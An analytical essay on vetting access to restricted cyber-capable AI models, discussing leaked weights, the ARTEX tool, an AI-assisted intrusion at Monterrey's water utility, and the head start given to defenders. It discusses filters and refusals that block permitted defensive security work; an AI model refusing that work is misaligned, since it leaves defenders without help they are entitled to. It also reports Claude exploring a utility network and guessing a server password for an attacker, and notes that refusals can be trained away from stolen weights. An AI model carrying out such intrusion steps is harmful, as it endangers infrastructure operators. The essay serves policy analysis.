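When a login leaks, the developer can disable it. The thief keeps whatever the model has already produced, including any working exploits, but cannot ask for more. If someone steals the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained model), the developer cannot get them back. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, train away its refusals and use it without the developer seeing any prompts.

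The spread of ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for testing defences, suggests how hard it is to recall a file once it has been published. Attackers were abusing ARTEX within weeks of its release in July, and it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers, but it does show that removing the original barely slowed the spread of copies.

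Operators in the trusted access programmes never receive the model weights, so the most they can leak is a login and their findings. The developer is responsible for protecting the weights. In October, researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the route ran through third-party software. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that the researchers reached sales, personnel and IT data, and that Anthropic closed the access the same day. Anthropic said they did not reach the weights or customers' conversations, but this was the second time in a year that outsiders got in through a supplier. A developer that asks a water company for background checks should be at least as strict with its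 own contractors.

### Attackers often do well without the restricted models

Between December 2025 and February 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses the intrusion at the utility from more than 350 recovered files, most of them AI-written scripts. The attacker used ordinary commercial models: Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

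The attacker showed little knowledge of plant equipment and no sign of having planned to attack it, but Claude supplied the missing knowledge. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude identified a server linking the office to the plant as a valuable target and tried to guess its password. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the operational technology.

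This case supports both sides of the argument about vetting. An attacker with no special access got deep into a water utility's office network, and the model then identified a route to the plant. But the attack stopped at a password, and a model that could find an unknown flaw in the server might not have needed one. Dragos concluded that the models made the attack faster but added no new techniques against industrial equipment. It recommends that operators monitor their plant networks as well as defend the boundary. Dragos sells such monitoring, but the advice is sound for any operator whose boundary depends on one password.

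Attackers have used AI in many cases besides Monterrey. Inc.'s *AI Is Changing How Cyber Attacks Happen* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied 832 AI-enabled threats from the year to March 2026, and that attackers used AI to prepare the attack in 67% of them. In the Chinese state-sponsored campaign of 2025, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. These cases all predate the restricted models, so they show that attackers could do harm without those models, but not how much more harm they would do with them.

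By autumn, attackers had less reason to open an account with a developer. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost to freely available attack tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to commercial models without permission. Even if the developer has checked the reseller's identity, it knows nothing about the buyer.

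The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were new and that good basic security would have prevented nearly all of them. The tools are also noisy, so defenders can spot them fairly easily for now.

On 5 December, the FBI issued a broader warning that attackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The same week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, some of them on infrastructure operators. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the tools cover every step from the first scan to the theft of data, and that they chain small configuration mistakes until they control a system, though people still choose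 the targets. The FBI named no victims. It wants basic containment, such as isolating a system, to run automatically with a review afterwards, which suits an office network much better than a pump controller.

The restricted models are still relevant. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK AI Security Institute. The test network contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Solving it takes a different skill from finding a forgotten password. An operator can defend against ARTEX by fixing known weaknesses, but it cannot fix a flaw it does not know about. If vetting keeps any important ability from attackers, it is the ability to find these unknown flaws.

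### How long the head start lasts

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models in the class of Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. That period, from 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027, has only just begun.

Rivals seem to have moved faster than that. OpenAI already had a specialised cyber model in June and has released two more since, and Google had one by July. It is hard to say exactly when either company matched Mythos Preview, because different developers' own tests are seldom comparable. But both limited their cyber models to vetted users, so these two rivals have not done what worried Anthropic most in the forecast, which was to release such a model without safeguards.

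Open-weight developers matter more for that, since no one can vet the users of a model that anyone can download. Open models have tended to trail the best ones by some months. Mythos Preview is now eight months old, so an open model may have caught up with it, but whether one has is unclear. In June the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the flaws described in the Amazon report, but those were fairly simple. The NCSC uses "capable" for models that exploit old weaknesses, which is a much lower bar than matching Mythos Preview.

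An operator's head start begins when it gets access to the model, not when the developer announces it. The table assumes that an unrestricted model as capable as Mythos Preview appears at either the start or the end of Anthropic's window, and that a plant has scheduled maintenance every three months.

| Operator gets access on | Head start if the equal appears on 2 December 2026 | Head start if it appears on 2 June 2027 |
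|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | Nearly 8 months, at least 2 maintenance windows | Nearly 14 months, at least 4 |
| 2 June 2026 | 6 months, at least 2 | 12 months, at least 4 |
| 6 October 2026 | Under 2 months, perhaps none | Nearly 8 months, at least 2 |
| 15 December 2026 | None | Over 5 months, at least 1 |

The launch partners, mostly large technology companies that can patch quickly, got the longest head start. Most power and water operators joined in June or later, although they need the time more because their equipment takes longer to repair. They get newer models than the one attackers would be catching up with, which helps them find vulnerabilities faster, but they still have to wait for the next scheduled outage to install fixes.

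There is some evidence that software companies have used the time well. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC says that large technology providers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in October. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the NCSC's later warning, because the attacks it described used old weaknesses, not newly found ones. VulnCheck also found that attackers have exploited hardly any of the flaws it credits Anthropic with finding.

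### What vetting costs defenders

A hospital that wants to investigate suspicious files faces only a small delay if Anthropic meets its two-day target. Offensive testers wait longer because Red Team reviews are taking more than the two-week target. A testing firm that waits six weeks loses half the time between two maintenance windows at the plant described above.

An approved organisation may still be unable to use the models when it needs them. Anthropic says that Mythos models reach customers of its cloud partners about five business days after approval. On Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon service for running AI models, only organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme for now. Anthropic also warns that its filters may still block permitted security work, so an approved analyst could be refused help during an intrusion.

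The June suspension was a much blunter disruption. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security industry, just as Anthropic was preparing to give more businesses access. Government concern about who had access was reportedly one reason for the suspension, though vetting did not cause it.

Refusals are harder to assess than delays. OpenAI's September figure counts the organisations it approved but not those it turned away, some of which may have been genuine defenders with poor paperwork. Small operators may also never apply. Lindner expects smaller companies to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks, and thinks defenders who do not use AI have no chance of keeping up.

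### Wide release or strict limits

People who want wide release can argue that restricting Mythos would have prevented almost nothing that attackers did in 2026. The intruders in Monterrey used commercial models, the autumn campaigns used open tools, and the water systems attacked in July had controllers exposed to the internet. Most defenders are still outside the programmes, and every month of vetting uses up more of a head start that may already be ending. Leaks become almost certain as membership grows, so the restriction fails just when the programmes start to reach the operators that need help. A model can also be widely released without releasing its weights. Fable 5 is already on general release with safeguards, and Anthropic can still monitor its users and block accounts.

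Someone can accept most of those facts and still support strict limits. Attackers use old weaknesses because they still work. Once operators fix them, attackers will need new flaws, and a model that finds those quickly would be far more useful to them than it is today. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The imbalance is greatest in plant equipment, since a substation may wait months for an outage before it can be patched, while the NCSC now wants IT teams to patch within hours. Developers who release too slowly can approve more people a week later, but those who release too much can't take back the exploits attackers have already made or, if they released the weights, the model itself.

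The case for strict limits is strongest for exploit development against industrial equipment, where a model could write a working attack on a breaker controller for anyone who has the login. It is weak for everyday defensive work such as log analysis or checking one's own code. Refusing those requests mostly hurts defenders, so this work is also the best argument for wide release.

Better incident reports could settle much of the remaining disagreement. Current reports seldom show whether the attacker needed a previously unknown flaw or which model helped find it. If a year of more detailed reports from water and power operators showed only default passwords and exposed controllers, strict limits would be hard to justify given the burden they now impose. A few attacks that used new flaws and were traced to a vetted user's leaked login would strongly support strict limits.

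The UK AI Security Institute could give each new open-weight model the test that two models have just solved, and publish the date when one first passes. After that date, keeping the same ability from a hospital would protect hardly anyone. Operators could report how many flaws they repaired at their sites, not only in code, during the head start. If they repaired almost none, a longer head start would not help them, and the money would be better spent on crews and spare controllers.

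Developers hold the remaining evidence. They know how many logins have leaked and how long each leak went unnoticed. Even 200 leaks a year do little harm if each ends within an hour, but a single leak that lasts two weeks could do a great deal. Developers also know whom they refused, so an independent reviewer could sample 100 refused applicants and find out how many were real hospitals and utilities, and whether any of those suffered a break-in while they waited.
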